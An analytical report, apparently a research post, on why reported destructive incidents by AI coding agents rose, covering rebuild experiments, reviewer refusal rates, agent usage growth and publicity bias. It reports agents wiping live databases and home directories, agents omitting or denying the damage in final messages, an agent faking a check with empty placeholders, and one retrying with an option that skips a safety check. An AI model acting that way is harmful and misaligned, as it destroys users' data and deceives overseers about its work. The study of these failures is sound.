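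The models differed widely, which the average doesn't show. GPT-5.6-luna never wiped the records, even when Wang and colleagues ran the rebuild another 60 times. GPT-5.6-sol wiped them in none of its three runs, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in one of three. Most of the damage therefore probably came from the other two models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

Wang and colleagues made 108 such rebuilds of 96 incidents. The five models caused harm in 18% to 33% of runs with the hazard and in at most 1% without it. The 48 rebuilds that don't involve an attacker are closer to destructive incidents. In those, the models caused harm in 20% to 31% of runs with the hazard and again in at most 1% without it.

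The low figure for the controls is unsurprising, because the researchers designed them so that the harm couldn't happen. They checked that even a model instructed to act recklessly caused none. The 18% to 33% figure is more informative because it measures how often current models still make the reported mistake when the hazard is present. Some of the hazards don't involve access, such as a very long inbox or an amount of money in an unexpected unit.

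Nobody supervised either version, so the comparison shows that the hazard matters but not whether supervision does. A loss like Replit's happens only if tests can reach the live data, an agent runs them, and nobody refuses the command, so changing any one of these prevents it. Separate databases could therefore prevent nearly all such losses, and so could a good reviewer. The shares of losses that each safeguard would prevent can add up to well over 100%.

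The environment affected harm rates far more than the choice among these five models did. Differences between rebuilds explained 75% of the variation, and differences between models explained 2%. GPT-5.6-luna never wiped the Replit records, but in another rebuild it ran a cleanup script that reached the home directory in all 30 repeats. It did no harm in 30 runs of that rebuild's control. If people supervise agents in some environments and leave them alone in others, the difference in environment could easily outweigh the effect of supervision.

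Wang and colleagues also ran two real products, Codex and Claude Code, unattended and without prompts on ten rebuilds of destructive actions. In nine of the ten, neither product did any harm in three runs. One of the nine was the Replit rebuild, where both products stopped to ask for permission because of the code freeze. Three runs are too few to rule out a common failure, since a mistake that happens half the time would go unseen one time in eight. Still, the results are evidence against the idea that an unattended agent will usually cause damage when it can.

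The exception was Claude Cowork's deletion of iCloud documents, which both products repeated in every run. The empty placeholders passed the check the user had asked for, so a person watching the session would probably have seen nothing wrong.

### Warnings and an ideal reviewer

A person in the session may know something that the agent doesn't. Wang and colleagues simulated this by adding a warning after each tool output, for example that the tests drop the live database. They tested each model on the rebuilds it had failed most often, where it caused harm in 85% to 98% of runs.

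| Change to the run | Runs with harm, range across the five models |
|---|---|
| None | 85% to 98% |
| Neutral note of the same length | 83% to 98% |
| Rule repeated in the user's message | 67% to 80% |
| Warning that names the hazard only | 58% to 82% |
| Warning that names the hazard and its consequence | 2.5% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) to 62% |

Repeating a rule helped only a little, which fits Jason Lemkin's experience with warnings in capital letters. Naming both the hazard and its consequence helped every model, but some models still caused harm in more than half of the runs. A user watching the agent could give the same warning only if they knew about the danger. A user who knew that the tests would wipe the live database would have good reason to fix the tests before starting the agent.

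The user's own request often contributed to the harm. Wang and colleagues returned to the first harmful step in each of 208 harmful runs and changed one thing at a time. In 63 of them, removing the request for that step, or the pressure in the task, at least halved the harm. People who have asked for a step are unlikely to refuse it when prompted for approval.

In another test, a simulated user approved only actions that the task had asked for. None of the five models caused harm in its 27 runs. At 18%, the lowest overall harm rate, we'd expect about five harmful runs per model, so this result is unlikely to be luck unless the rebuilds were unusually easy. However, requiring approval could also keep a model from finishing its tasks. GPT-5.6-luna finished only 7 of 27 tasks with the simulated user, compared with 94 of 234 without a safeguard. The other four models finished a larger share with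 the simulated user. These comparisons are rough because the two sets contain different tasks.

The simulated user is close to a perfect reviewer. It applies the same rule to every request, doesn't get tired and has no deadline. Real reviewers have to work out whether an action is part of the task. Anthropic's testers refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands. Participants in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) did much better, but still approved 96 of 238 actions that went beyond the task (40%).

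To compare these reviewers, suppose an agent would cause harm in 25 of 100 runs that contain a hazard, and that refusing the harmful command always prevents it.

| Safeguard | Harmful runs out of 100 |
|---|---|
| None | 25 |
| A reviewer who refuses as often as Anthropic's testers | 22 |
| A reviewer who refuses as often as the participants in the permission policy experiment | 10 |
| The simulated user | 0 |
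| Hazard removed, no reviewer | At most 1 |

Unattended runs in bypass mode would be about 2.5 times as risky as runs approved by the better human reviewers, and 1.16 times as risky as runs approved by Anthropic's testers. It's hard to know which group is closer to ordinary users. The commands in Anthropic's test were clearly dangerous and should have been easier to spot, so the testers' lower score suggests that attention varies a lot between settings.

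Removing the hazard does about as well as the perfect reviewer and better than either group of real people. But the researchers knew what to remove because the incident had already happened. Lemkin's team thought it already had separate databases. A company in that position can still keep live passwords away from its agents without having to predict the particular mistake.

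## Growth in the use of agents and in the share of runs left unattended

People used coding agents roughly 10 to 40 times as much in late 2026 as in mid-2025. The share of runs they left unattended probably rose too, but the available figures don't show by how much, because most of them measure whether the agent had to ask for approval, not whether anyone was there. The share also had less room to grow than usage did. If a fifth of runs were already unattended in mid-2025, it could rise at most fivefold.

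### How much more people use agents

The companies' figures don't count runs, so we have to estimate the growth from users, revenue and code.

OpenAI's Codex has the most complete series of user numbers. It had more than 1.6 million weekly users in early March 2026, according to Fortune (2026), and more than 5 million on 2 June, according to OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026). *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), which draws on OpenAI's usage data, reports that weekly users grew more than fivefold between 1 January and 1 June, so Codex must have started the year with about a million weekly users or fewer.

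The number of active Codex users reached 20 million in August, according to 虎嗅网's *OpenAI Codex活跃用户破2000万，Claude Code增速放缓* (2026), and 40 million in October, according to 新浪科技's *Tibo的Codex翻盘记* (2026). These later figures exaggerate the growth in coding because Codex's desktop app became the new ChatGPT desktop app in July, and OpenAI's announcements that month covered Codex together with ChatGPT Work, its agent for office tasks.

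Use of Codex also started from almost nothing, since OpenAI released it in April 2025 as a limited command-line tool. Between August 2025 and June 2026, the number of non-developers using it on personal accounts grew 137-fold, according to OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026). The increase is that large mostly because so few of them used it in August.

Anthropic (2026) reported that Claude Code's weekly users doubled in the first six weeks of 2026. According to 虎嗅网, Claude Code's annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) rose from $2.5 billion in February to more than $14 billion in June. One data company estimated that growth then slowed to 5.2% over the four weeks to 10 August.

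Anthropic's total revenue, which includes chatbot subscriptions, was about twelve times what it had been a year earlier in the third quarter of 2026, according to its securities filing. Revenue understates growth in use when tasks get cheaper. *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Opus 5.5 cut customers' cost per task by 40% compared with Opus 5. At the lower cost, twelve times the revenue would pay for 20 times as many tasks of the same size. But tasks have been getting bigger. The estimated value of an average Claude Code session rose by 27% between October 2025 and April 2026, according to *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (Anthropic, 2026).

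Pull requests, which are code changes submitted for review, are a closer measure of work done. Agents opened about 4 million on GitHub in September 2025 and more than 17 million in March 2026, according to figures from The Information cited by Claw Times (2026). For later months, the tracking site Amplifying counts agent-marked pull requests on public projects. Six agents opened about 690,000 in a week in early June, based on Amplifying's *Coding Agents* (2026), and about 2.1 million in a week in late October, based on its *Agent Trends* (2026).

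That threefold rise is uncertain. Developers can turn the marks off, private projects don't appear at all, and large counts can vary by 30% to 40% when Amplifying repeats a measurement. The share of sampled pull requests with an agent's mark also rose much less, from 17.4% in June to 21% at the end of October. In a smaller sample in early December, Amplifying (2026) found 17.8%. If marked pull requests tripled between June and October, the number of unmarked ones must have risen to almost two and a half times its June level, and agents probably wrote some of those too.

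Greptile (2026), which sells automated code review, found that the share of pull requests written entirely by agents rose from 0.86% in February 2025 to 27.6% in April 2026, a 32-fold increase. Data on adoption by project also show an increase, but not its rate. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) estimated that 15% to 19% of GitHub projects showed traces of an agent in mid-October 2025. *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (2026) found that agents were already ubiquitous in its sample, which contained only new projects.

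| Measure | Period | Growth | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex weekly users | January to June 2026 | Over 5 times | Ignores how much each person uses it |
| Codex weekly users, later including ChatGPT Work | January to October 2026 | About 40 times or more | Includes office work by October |
| Claude Code annualised revenue | February to June 2026 | Over 5 times | Prices and task sizes changed |
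| Anthropic revenue | Third quarter of 2025 to third quarter of 2026 | About 12 times | Covers all products |
| Agents' pull requests on GitHub | September 2025 to March 2026 | About 4 times | Misses runs that open none |
| Marked pull requests from six agents | June to October 2026 | About 3 times | Misses private and unmarked work |
| Share of pull requests written entirely by agents | February 2025 to April 2026 | 32 times | One company's data |

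User numbers are a poor guide to the number of runs because a small share of users accounts for most of the usage. At Cursor (2026), the top 10% of users consume nearly two-thirds of all tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes.

The table also leaves out two of the agents in the well-known cases, Replit's agent and Gemini CLI. Amplifying's *Coding Agents Index* (2026) reports that Replit's agent had produced 8.8 million commits and pull requests by June 2026, but a running total doesn't show a growth rate. Amplifying's weekly series covers Google's Jules but not Gemini CLI.

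Together, the two counts of pull requests imply roughly 13-fold growth from September 2025 to October 2026, if the number of pull requests did not change between March and June. But Claude Code's annualised revenue more than doubled between the end of March and June. If pull requests did the same, the growth would be about 30-fold. A range of 10 to 40 times since mid-2025 covers both results, as well as the growth in Anthropic's revenue and Greptile's figure. This range is a judgement, and some individual products grew faster.

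Accidents in the ROGUE-AI catalogue rose sevenfold from an average month of 2025 to an average month in the first ten months of 2026. If use grew at a steady rate, a 10- to 40-fold rise from July 2025 to the end of October 2026 would amount to a rise of about 5- to 12-fold between the same two averages.

### Sessions without approval

Experienced Claude Code users choose full automatic approval more often than newcomers, but this doesn't show that the overall share of such sessions rose, because newcomers were arriving quickly. Suppose, in line with Anthropic's February 2026 study, that experienced users choose it in 40% of sessions and newcomers in 20%. If each group accounts for half of all sessions, the overall share is 30%. If newcomers then grow to three quarters of sessions, the overall share falls to 25%, even if the rate within each group stays the same.

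We also can't compare these rates with the 25% of interactive sessions that started in bypass mode, because that figure leaves out auto mode, which Anthropic introduced after the February study. In August, Anthropic reported that 62% of users had at some point used bypass mode or told Claude Code to stop asking about a shell command. A single click months earlier is enough to count, so we can infer little about an ordinary session from the 62% figure.

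Standing permissions give clearer evidence of a trend. In June 2026, the share of active terminal users who had written one for shell commands was growing by about one percentage point a week. With these permissions, users were removing approval prompts from their sessions without changing the mode.

None of these figures measures whether the user was away. A user can turn off approval prompts and still read the output, or leave them on and walk away while the agent continues under permissions already granted.

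Anthropic's February study came closer to measuring whether a human was present. Claude reviewed a sample of nearly a million actions from Anthropic's public API, the service other companies use to build on its models, and judged that 73% had a human in the loop in some way. Manual checks showed that Claude sometimes saw human involvement where there was none, but was nearly always right when it found none. At least 27% of the actions therefore probably had no human involved, unless customers had reviewers whom Anthropic couldn't see. Claude found no human involvement in 33% of actions for highly complex tasks and 13% for the simplest.

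This is the best available estimate of how often agents work unattended, but it doesn't apply directly to coding runs. Only about half of the actions involved software engineering, and a run with 500 actions counted 500 times as much as a run with one. The data also come from a single point in time, so they don't show a trend.

### Longer runs

Long runs are indirect evidence that users are away. Between late September 2025 and early January 2026, the 99.9th percentile length of Claude Code turns rose from under 25 minutes to over 45, while nearly every percentile below the 99th was stable. The longest turns have since shortened somewhat. Anthropic suggests that this may be because new users arrived and people returned to more tightly defined work after the holidays.

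The typical turn still lasts only about 45 seconds, but such short turns make up little of the agents' working time. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code runs for an average of 20 hours a week per user, which would take 1,600 turns at 45 seconds each. Few people give that many instructions, so most of the hours must come from longer turns, a minority of very heavy users or automated work.

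Some heavy users can't watch everything their agents do. Johnston and colleagues found that OpenAI employees at the 99th percentile of use ran about 71 hours of Codex work a day in June 2026, spread across several agents. Someone who watched one agent at a time for ten hours a day would leave about 61 hours unwatched. The median employee ran Codex for 2.5 hours a day, which one person could watch in full. People outside OpenAI used Codex much less.

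But people outside the company have started to hand over bigger jobs. The share of individual Codex users who made at least one request that would have taken an experienced person more than eight hours rose from 2.1% in December 2025 to 25.6% by May 2026. These times are a model's estimates, and the agent may have finished much sooner, but users have more reason to leave an agent unattended on a job of that size.

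### The change of default in August 2026

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. Users who had pinned another default kept it, while some others received a one-time offer to switch. After the change, a session could run without permission prompts because the user had never opened the settings, whereas previously someone had usually chosen to turn the prompts off.

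The new default probably caused a jump in the share of sessions without human approval, even if just as many people were at their desks. A deletion in auto mode after that date is therefore weak evidence that the user had left, or even that they had chosen to give up prompts. But the new default also made leaving more practical, because the agent no longer had to wait at each prompt.

Unattended runs also became harder to treat as one group, because they differ in whether anything reviews the agent's commands. In bypass mode nothing does, while in auto mode a second model does. In Anthropic's experiment, that model caught dangerous commands far more often than the human testers did. The unattended share could therefore rise while the loss rate falls. Gusto, which makes payroll software, adopted auto mode because constant prompts were pushing its engineers towards bypass mode, so for those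 engineers the switch added a check.

The new default came too late to explain most of the rise in reports. The ROGUE-AI catalogue covers ten months of 2026, and the default applied for only about two and a half of them. Customers on the Enterprise plan still had to opt in at first. The number of failures that Al Hasan and Biswas collected had already jumped in July 2025.

### Scheduled and background runs

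Claude Code can repeat a task in a loop, work in the background or start on a schedule, and Codex has a comparable feature called Automations. In *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, Osmani calls the most hands-off version "management by exception", where a person steps in only when something fails.

Scripted runs are the most likely to be unattended, but the main usage studies leave many of them out. Anthropic excluded them from its June study and said only that the excluded use was "a substantial share of activity". Its figures on automatic approval and bypass mode also cover only interactive sessions, so they omit runs that start with no one present.

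The growth of cloud agents is some evidence that more runs are left unattended, since these agents work on a remote computer and return a pull request when they finish. At Cursor, which sells such agents, they wrote 35% of pull requests in early 2026, according to daily.dev. Their share of merged pull requests rose from 10% in December to 56% by July, according to 0dev's *Cursor AI Reports 56% of Merged Pull Requests Now Generated by Cloud*. Cursor is hardly a typical software company, but Jellyfish, whose data cover more than 1,300 companies, found that autonomous agents opened 48% of pull requests at the top adopters.

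People still supervise some of this work. In Cursor's June 2026 data, about a third of cloud conversations with a single turn led to a pull request, compared with more than four in five of those with 12 or more turns. Someone who sends a dozen instructions is checking on the work, even if they don't see each command. A cloud agent also normally works on a copy of the project, so the number of these runs can grow quickly without putting many home directories at risk.

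Weekend activity may also partly reflect scheduled work. In Amplifying's June figures, Claude Code had 14.4% fewer marked pull requests on weekend days than on weekdays. In the figures for May to October, it had 0.9% more. An increase in scheduled agents would produce this change, since they run on weekends too, but so would an increase in hobbyists. Amplifying treats the weekend dip as a sign of whether an agent's users are businesses or consumers.

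### How absence adds to the number of runs

Unattended operation has caused some of the growth in use. Someone who has to watch each 30-minute job can complete 12 in a six-hour day. If they spend only five minutes describing each job and five reviewing the result, they can complete 36.

Johnston and colleagues report that Codex users can start several tasks and step in when an agent needs help. In one week of June 2026, 28.6% of Codex users at OpenAI ran five or more agents at the same time at least once. This was much less common outside the company, where about two-thirds of users never ran two agents at once and most of the others never ran more than two.

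The number of Codex users grew more than fivefold in five months, while most people still ran one agent at a time, so parallel work probably explains only a small part of the growth outside OpenAI. These figures miss part of the effect of unattended work, because someone can queue jobs to run one after another overnight.

Anthropic found that Team and Enterprise users who adopted auto mode completed about 25% more pull requests. They may have been more productive anyway. But even if auto mode caused the whole difference and every user gained as much, the gain would explain little of the growth in agent use. If use rose 20-fold, it would still have risen 16-fold without that gain. The effect on runs could be larger than the effect on finished work, since a person who doesn't have to watch can start three attempts and keep the best one.

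Unattended operation may also have attracted new users. Someone who had to watch every command might do the work themselves instead, and a manager with no time to supervise an agent might never try one. User counts don't show how many of the new users would have used agents anyway. Anthropic could measure part of the effect on existing users by comparing how many runs the same people started before and after 14 August.

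## Which incidents become public

Nobody knows what share of destructive incidents become public, or whether that share has grown since mid-2025. A loss enters a catalogue only if someone notices it, blames the agent and posts about it, other people spread the story, and a cataloguer finds it. There is some evidence about what makes each step more likely, but almost all of it comes from losses that were catalogued.

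Modest increases at several steps can greatly increase the number of catalogued incidents, because the rates multiply. Suppose, using invented numbers, that victims notice 90% of losses, blame the agent for 80% of those, and write public posts about 5% of the losses they blame on it. If 10% of those posts spread and cataloguers find half of the ones that do, 18 of every 10,000 losses reach the catalogue. If the last three rates each rose by half, about 61 would reach it, more than three times as many, even if agents destroyed no more data than before.

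### Noticing the loss and blaming the agent

A user who comes back to a finished run will probably read the agent's last message first, and that message often leaves out the damage. When Wang and colleagues recreated reported incidents, the agent omitted or denied the harm in its final message in 77 of 136 harmful sessions with Gemini 3.5 Flash and in 18 of 49 with GPT-5.6-luna. These counts include some harm other than destruction, such as leaked data. Someone who reads that a cleanup succeeded may not notice a missing folder for weeks, and may then blame a sync service or themselves.

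An agent is much easier to blame when it admits the damage. In *Claude deleted my one week work!*, a post on Google's developer forum, Saw_Moe quoted the agent's admission that it had deleted the whole web app while trying to delete one conflicting folder. Saw_Moe blamed Claude in the title, but the reply pointed to the bug reports for Antigravity, Google's coding product. The agent was apparently Antigravity running Anthropic's model, so a cataloguer could reasonably list the case under Google or Anthropic.

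### Posting and spreading the story

Jason Lemkin could get attention more easily than most victims because he already had an audience for his Replit experiment. According to the San Francisco news site SFist, he announced the deletion on 18 July 2025 and shared screenshots in which the agent called it a "catastrophic failure of judgment". Two days later, Replit's chief executive publicly acknowledged the post, announced fixes and offered Lemkin a refund.

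That reply probably helped the story spread, because in it the vendor confirmed a loss that the public had known about only from Lemkin's posts and screenshots. The fixes, which Lemkin praised as "mega improvements", also gave journalists something new to report. SFist's article alone cites four other outlets.

A vendor's reply can also move later reports out of public view. In the reply to Saw_Moe, the vendor apologised, promised an investigation and recommended filing bug reports directly through Antigravity. If those reports go only to Google, outside researchers can't count them.

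Anuraag Gupta lost only some files from his experiments, but Gemini CLI's apology was memorable: "I have failed you completely and catastrophically." He filed a bug report on GitHub and, as anuraag2601, posted *I watched Gemini CLI hallucinate and delete my files* on Hacker News, where it received 304 points. Mashable reported on the GitHub post, and Slashdot shared Mashable's story with the apology in the headline. The Ukrainian technology site dev.ua also used a version of the apology as a title, *I have completely and catastrophically failed you*.

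Editors clearly liked the apology, but we can't tell how much it helped make Gupta's case public. We'd have to compare the case with similar losses where the agent apologised blandly or not at all, and most of those probably never reached a journalist.

The last step depends on the cataloguer's rules. The AI Incident Database has five news reports for the Replit deletion and one for Gemini CLI, but it counts each case as one incident, so heavy coverage doesn't inflate its total. Coverage has more effect on whether a loss is recorded at all. The OECD's monitor collects AI incidents automatically from news outlets, so it will miss a deletion reported only on GitHub.

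Some counting rules keep the total down when similar incidents recur. If a new event has the same causes, harms and AI system as a known one, the AI Incident Database files it under the first as a "variant" instead of listing it separately. A tenth case of Claude Code deleting a home directory in the same way might therefore not increase the count.

To compile the ROGUE-AI catalogue, Wang and colleagues had AI agents search the web in six rounds. The first round used eight written briefs, one for each area of agent use, and the later rounds used fixed sets of queries. The team acknowledges that the catalogue probably over-represents the kinds of incident that people write about.

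### Whether one story prompts another

Gupta lost his files on 21 July, three days after Lemkin's post. dev.ua presented the loss as the second notable case of its kind, and the AI Incident Database's editors linked the two. The Replit story can't have prompted Gupta to report an old loss, because he still had his files when it came out. At most, it made him more willing to post about the loss or journalists more willing to pay attention to it.

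The Hacker News thread that anuraag2601 started contains more direct evidence. A commenter there whose database Claude had deleted might never have mentioned the loss in public without Gupta's story to respond to. This is a single anonymous comment, though, and catalogues rarely include comments.

Earlier cases also affect how people present later ones. In *Gemini CLI Bug Report*, a user accused the program of deleting folders that belonged to rival AI tools and cited its "documented history" of deleting production code. Journalists also refer to earlier cases. *Did AI Really Delete This Reality Show's Entire Season* (Prada, 2026), an article about a lost television series, opens with an earlier deletion by an agent running Claude, apparently the PocketOS case, and continues, "Well, it happened again".

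Drug safety researchers have studied this problem for much longer. In 2007, the Eltroxin thyroid tablets sold in New Zealand changed in appearance and inactive ingredients, though the active ingredient stayed the same. Reports of side effects had been very rare, but they rose into the hundreds and then past a thousand as the media covered the story. *Impact of television coverage on the number and type of symptoms reported during a health scare* (Faasse, Gamble and colleagues, 2012) found that reports rose after national television items about the drug, especially reports of symptoms the items had mentioned.

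We can infer little about coding agents from the size of that effect, because a user is less likely to imagine a missing database than a patient is to imagine a side effect such as tiredness. Publicity could still affect whether victims blame the agent and whether they post about the incident.

Researchers could look for the same pattern in agent incidents by comparing the date of each loss with the date of the first report. If a big story prompts people to report old losses, the gap between the two dates should widen in the following weeks. In ROGUE-AI, Wang and colleagues count incidents by when someone first reported them, so a developer who lost a database in 2025 and wrote about it in 2026 would add to the 2026 figure.

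Researchers could also check whether later reports imitate the famous ones. Saw_Moe's post presents the agent's confession near the start, much like the coverage of Gupta's case. The similarity could be imitation, but agents readily produce confessions when users ask what happened, so victims would often have one to quote even without imitating anyone.

### Losses that stay hidden

Anthropic's internal incident log gives a rare view of mistakes inside a company. Besides the deleted branches, it includes an agent that tried to change the structure of a live database and one that uploaded an engineer's GitHub login token to an internal computing cluster. In another case, a safety check stopped an agent from releasing software, and the agent tried again with an option that skips the check. Outsiders know about these events because Anthropic used them to explain what its automatic check should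 block. A company without such a product has little reason to publish its log, and good reason to keep it private if it has customers.

Losses that people can quickly undo are probably even harder to find, because a developer who restores yesterday's copy in five minutes has little to report. Four of the eleven well-known cases did end with the data recovered, but none of the four was a routine restore from the victim's own backup.

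Near misses are by nature unlikely to become public. Anthropic built its test set of 52 dangerous actions from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. The company says the set is small because each example requires Claude to attempt something dangerous in a real session and someone to record and label it.

Published cases understate the benefit of supervision because they include the times when a person failed to stop an agent but leave out nearly all the times when a person succeeded. If a developer refuses a command that would have erased a live database, no data disappears and there is nothing to post, whereas the same command run unattended can cause a loss that makes the news.

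Aviation has partly solved the problem of unreported incidents through NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which has collected confidential reports from pilots, air traffic controllers and others since the 1970s. Most of the reports describe events that didn't end in an accident. Pilots have a reason to report because the US aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that they report promptly. An engineer whose AI agent deletes a company database has no comparable protection for reporting it.

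Even with that incentive, NASA warns that the number of reports on a topic can't show how common the problem is, because reporting is voluntary and some people are more likely to report than others. According to NASA, the count is at best a minimum, since 100 reports of a problem suggest it happened at least 100 times.

The same limits apply to agents. In addition, some reports about agents describe events that didn't happen, so a count of these reports can't serve as a minimum number of incidents.

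### How often the reports are wrong

Wang and colleagues checked each of 253 reported incidents against the most detailed source they could open, such as a company's postmortem, a security advisory or the victim's account.

| Result of the check | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Stood as recorded | 168 | 66% |
| Needed a correction | 76 | 30% |
| Conflicted with the source | 2 | 1% |
| Remained unconfirmed | 7 | 3% |

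Most corrections concerned a number, a date or a model's name. Mistakes like these rarely cast doubt on whether an incident happened, though a wrong date could move one from 2025 to 2026. Even if all seven unconfirmed incidents were false, only nine of the 253 would drop out, too few to produce the sevenfold rise in incidents that involved no attacker.

The check is weaker than the table suggests, because it can detect a false report only if somebody has published a better account. A large company may investigate an incident and publish what it found. But when someone posts that an agent deleted their home directory, the post is often the most detailed source, and comparing the record with the post can't show that the user typed the command. The two contradicted reports are therefore a minimum for the number of false ones. Of the 199 incidents in the catalogue, 29 are sourced only from news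 stories.

AI agents also did most of the checking. A person stepped in when no agent could confirm a source, so an agent's confident mistake could have gone unnoticed.

Missing details are a bigger problem than false ones for working out whether anyone was watching the agent. Wang and colleagues found that reports seldom include the earlier conversation or the output the agent saw just before the harmful action, which are the parts of a transcript most likely to show whether a user was still there.

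### The Swedish television series

One of the two contradicted reports spread worldwide as a story about an unsupervised agent. On 14 October 2026 the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet reported that an AI agent had deleted the finished second series of *The Challenge Sverige*, a reality competition due on the channel TV4 on 22 November. The newspaper's unnamed sources blamed the production company, Mastiff, for giving the agent access to the server that held the edited episodes.

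TV4 didn't confirm this. Its press officer, Ludvig Ternstedt, told Aftonbladet that a technical breakdown had delayed the series, but that TV4 did not know of any AI involvement (Örn, 2026, *TV4 skjuter upp premiär*). The headline on Örn's summary still stated as fact that an AI agent had deleted the season. About eight minutes later, Ålandstidningen, a newspaper in Finland's Åland islands, published a news agency's version, *Tekniskt haveri* ("Technical breakdown", 2026), whose headline did not mention AI.

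The AI version spread much further. By that afternoon, Euronews' *Did an AI agent delete an entire season* (2026) was describing the claim as disputed. Landymore's *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show* (2026) followed later the same day. No agent had apologised this time, but the story still had a good quote from the programme's presenter, the comedian Ahmed Berhan, who joked to Aftonbladet that he had always known AI would be the death of him. TechRadar used the joke in the headline of *AI agent reportedly wipes entire season of Swedish TV show before premiere*.

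TV4 then investigated, found that no AI had been involved, and blamed human error. Its programme director, Mia Lindqvist, told Aftonbladet that a backup had failed (Priestley, 2026, *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*). The raw footage survived, so the editors could recut the series, but the premiere moved to 2027.

The finding was public by 15 October, and some outlets printed it under headlines that blamed an agent. The clearest example is Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*. The article itself reported that TV4 had blamed "the human factor" and not AI. It also acknowledged that nobody had reported what the agent's job on the server was, so the headline had no basis for calling it unsupervised.

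Prada's article had the reverse problem, giving TV4's explanation under the headline and the AI version in the text. A day later, Utley (2026) still attributed the deletion to AI in its headline, *An Entire Season Of The Challenge Reportedly Got Deleted By AI*. Trade publications corrected the story, including C21Media in *TV4 blames human error rather than rogue AI for Challenge Sweden delay*, but far fewer people read them.

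TV4's version is more credible than the original because it comes from a named executive and an investigation, while the AI claim came from unnamed sources. TV4 also had little obvious reason to invent human error, which is at least as embarrassing as a rogue agent. However, the investigation seems to have been quick, and the published finding leaves out who deleted the files and how.

Someone sorting incidents by headline would have counted this one as an unattended agent run, but as far as anyone has established, no run took place.

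### Whether publicity favours supervised or unsupervised losses

A person who is present during the session can more easily publicise a loss. They may see the deletion happen, so they know what to blame, and they have the conversation on the screen. They can also ask the agent what went wrong and get a quotable apology, as Gupta did after asking Gemini to undo the moves. An unattended scripted run may leave only a log, which may end with a report of success.

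Unattended losses also attract more attention because they can be larger. With nobody there to interrupt, a slow deletion can run to the end. Summer Yue stopped OpenClaw after it had deleted hundreds of emails, but if it had run overnight, it might have deleted all her old mail. "Nobody was watching" is also an explanation that readers easily understand. SFist wrote that criticism of the Replit deletion centred on the agent's "unsupervised autonomy", although evidence conflicts on whether Lemkin was present.

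Embarrassment could keep either kind of loss out of the news. Users who switched off permission prompts can expect strangers to blame them, and so can users who approved the destructive command. Some will post anyway but leave that detail out, so the loss becomes public but nobody can classify it. For example, the Reddit user whose Mac lost its home directory answered other questions but not the ones about bypass mode.

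Published reports probably over-represent losses that happened with a person in the session, because it is easier to describe something you saw. Headlines probably overstate how many losses were unattended, since an editor can add "unsupervised" without knowing who was there. Both are guesses, and a survey asking agent users about unpublished losses would be a much better guide.

If people consistently published one kind of loss more often than the other, the effect on the trend would be limited. Suppose they publish 2% of losses that happen with someone present and 1% of unattended ones, and the unattended share of losses grows from 20% to 60%. The overall publicity rate then falls from 1.8% to 1.4%, so reports understate the growth in losses by about a fifth. If the rates are reversed, the overall rate rises from 1.2% to 1.6%, and reports overstate the growth by a third. When one kind of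 loss is twice as likely to become public as the other, a change in the mix can at most double the number of reports from a given number of losses. Publicity could explain a sevenfold rise only if people published a much larger share of both kinds than they did in 2025.

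## How much of the rise each factor can account for

If the share of unattended runs doubled and nothing else changed, reports of losses could at most double, however dangerous unattended runs are. Agent accidents in the catalogue by Wang and colleagues rose about sevenfold. Based on current estimates of how many dangerous actions people refuse, doubling the unattended share would add between 3% and 23% to reported losses, so most of the rise must have other causes.

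### The formula and its ceiling

To isolate the effect of unattended operation, we can split the loss rate in the basic formula (runs × loss rate × publicity rate) by whether a person was present:

reports = N × r × [1 + (R − 1)u] × p

- N is the number of runs.
- r is the loss rate of runs with a person present.
- R is the relative risk, the loss rate of unattended runs divided by r.
- u is the share of runs that are unattended, from 0 to 1.
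- p is the publicity rate, which for now is the same for both kinds of run.

The bracketed term comes from averaging the loss rate across runs. A share 1 − u of runs has the loss rate r, and the remaining share u has the loss rate R × r, so the average is r × [(1 − u) + Ru], which simplifies to r × [1 + (R − 1)u].

If only the unattended share changes, from u₀ to u₁, then N, r and p cancel out. Reports are multiplied by

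[1 + (R − 1)u₁] ÷ [1 + (R − 1)u₀]

Suppose people start 10,000 runs, with a loss rate of 1 in 1,000 for attended runs and 1 in 100 for unattended runs. If 20% of runs are unattended, there are 8 attended losses and 20 unattended losses, or 28 in total. If 40% are unattended, there are 6 attended losses and 40 unattended losses, or 46 in total, so reports rise by 64%.

Doubling the unattended share doubled the unattended losses in this example, but the attended losses fell, so the total less than doubled. For any R above 1, the factor stays below u₁/u₀, because that inequality simplifies to u₀ < u₁, which is true whenever the unattended share has grown. A larger R only brings the factor closer to u₁/u₀. At R = 100, increasing the unattended share from 20% to 40% raises reports by 95%.

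Unattended runs can therefore cause most losses without explaining most of the rise. In the example, having someone present for every run would cut losses from 46 to 10, but most of that risk already existed when 20% of runs were unattended.

The 20% and 40% are illustrative. They are the rates of full automatic approval among new and experienced users in Anthropic's February study, which didn't measure whether users were away.

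### Relative risk from what people catch

If refusals are the only protection a person provides, the 13.6% refusal rate in Anthropic's experiment puts R at about 1.16. Increasing the unattended share from 20% to 40% would then raise reports by about 3%. The increase is 4% with the testers' refusal rate from early in a session and 1% with their rate after 50 prompts.

People may do better when the prompt is clearer. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, 34 people without software backgrounds approved or refused every action an agent proposed in a simulated day. They refused 59.6% of the actions that went beyond the task, which gives an R of about 2.5 and a 23% rise in reports. One of those actions was the permanent deletion of an old work timesheet, which 12 of the 34 approved. For that action alone, R would be 2.8 and the rise 27%. However,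 these participants answered only 18 prompts, each of which described the action in plain language. A developer has a harder job when interpreting a long shell command after dozens of others that day.

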